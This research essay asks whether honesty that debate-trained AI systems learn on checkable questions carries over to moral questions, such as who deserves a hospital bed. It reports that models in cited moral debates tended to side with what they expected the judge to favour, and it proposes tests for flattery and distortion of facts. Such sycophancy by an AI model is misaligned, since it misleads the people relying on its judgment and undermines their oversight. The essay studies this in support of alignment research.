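Some researchers hope that a system that has learned to be honest on questions people can check won't need supervision on value questions. UK AISI expresses a version of this hope in its post, suggesting that if a theorem guaranteed a low error rate, developers should in practice take seriously the possibility of "something close to full intent alignment", meaning that the system was really trying to do what they wanted. The same post lists the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, because it is unclear how far honest answers from a system that isn't merely pretending to be aligned would lead to good actions in alignment research.

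It is reasonable to hope that honesty learned in factual debates will carry over to the checkable parts of a value question. A system that has learned not to misstate survival figures in medical debates will probably not misstate them in a debate about who deserves a hospital bed. It might also report accurately that a principle has an unwelcome implication, or that doctors disagree.

It is less clear what honesty would mean for the rest. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. By that definition, a system can be honest about the bed only if it knows the correct answer, and answering questions about code correctly gives it no obvious way to learn that. In everyday speech, honesty means saying what you believe, so a system that sincerely believed that old people's lives matter less would be honest when it said so, even if the belief was wrong. Training on questions where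 the system's beliefs are correct doesn't show whether it has learned to say what it believes or to give the correct answer.

The existing evidence isn't encouraging, but it is indirect. Developers had trained the models in Carro and colleagues' moral debates to be honest, among other things, and the models still tended to take the side they expected the judge to favour. But choosing a side in a debate isn't the same as lying to someone who wants a sincere opinion.

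A direct test would be difficult to design. Researchers could train debaters only on questions with known answers and then ask them value questions, but they would have no way to score the replies. Carro and colleagues had this problem when choosing topics for their later study with human judges. They wanted questions that had identifiable answers and that people already had opinions about, but found that the subjects people feel most strongly about, such as divisive political ones, often have no objective answer.

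Researchers could still test the parts that have answers. They could check whether a system trained on checkable questions states the facts of a moral dilemma correctly when the judge would prefer different facts, gives the same moral advice to judges with opposing leanings, and admits that a question is undecided when the judge's own preferences are circular. Failing these tests would show that the system's honesty didn't carry over. A system that passed would have shown that it doesn't flatter the judge or distort the facts, but it could still be wrong about who should get the bed.
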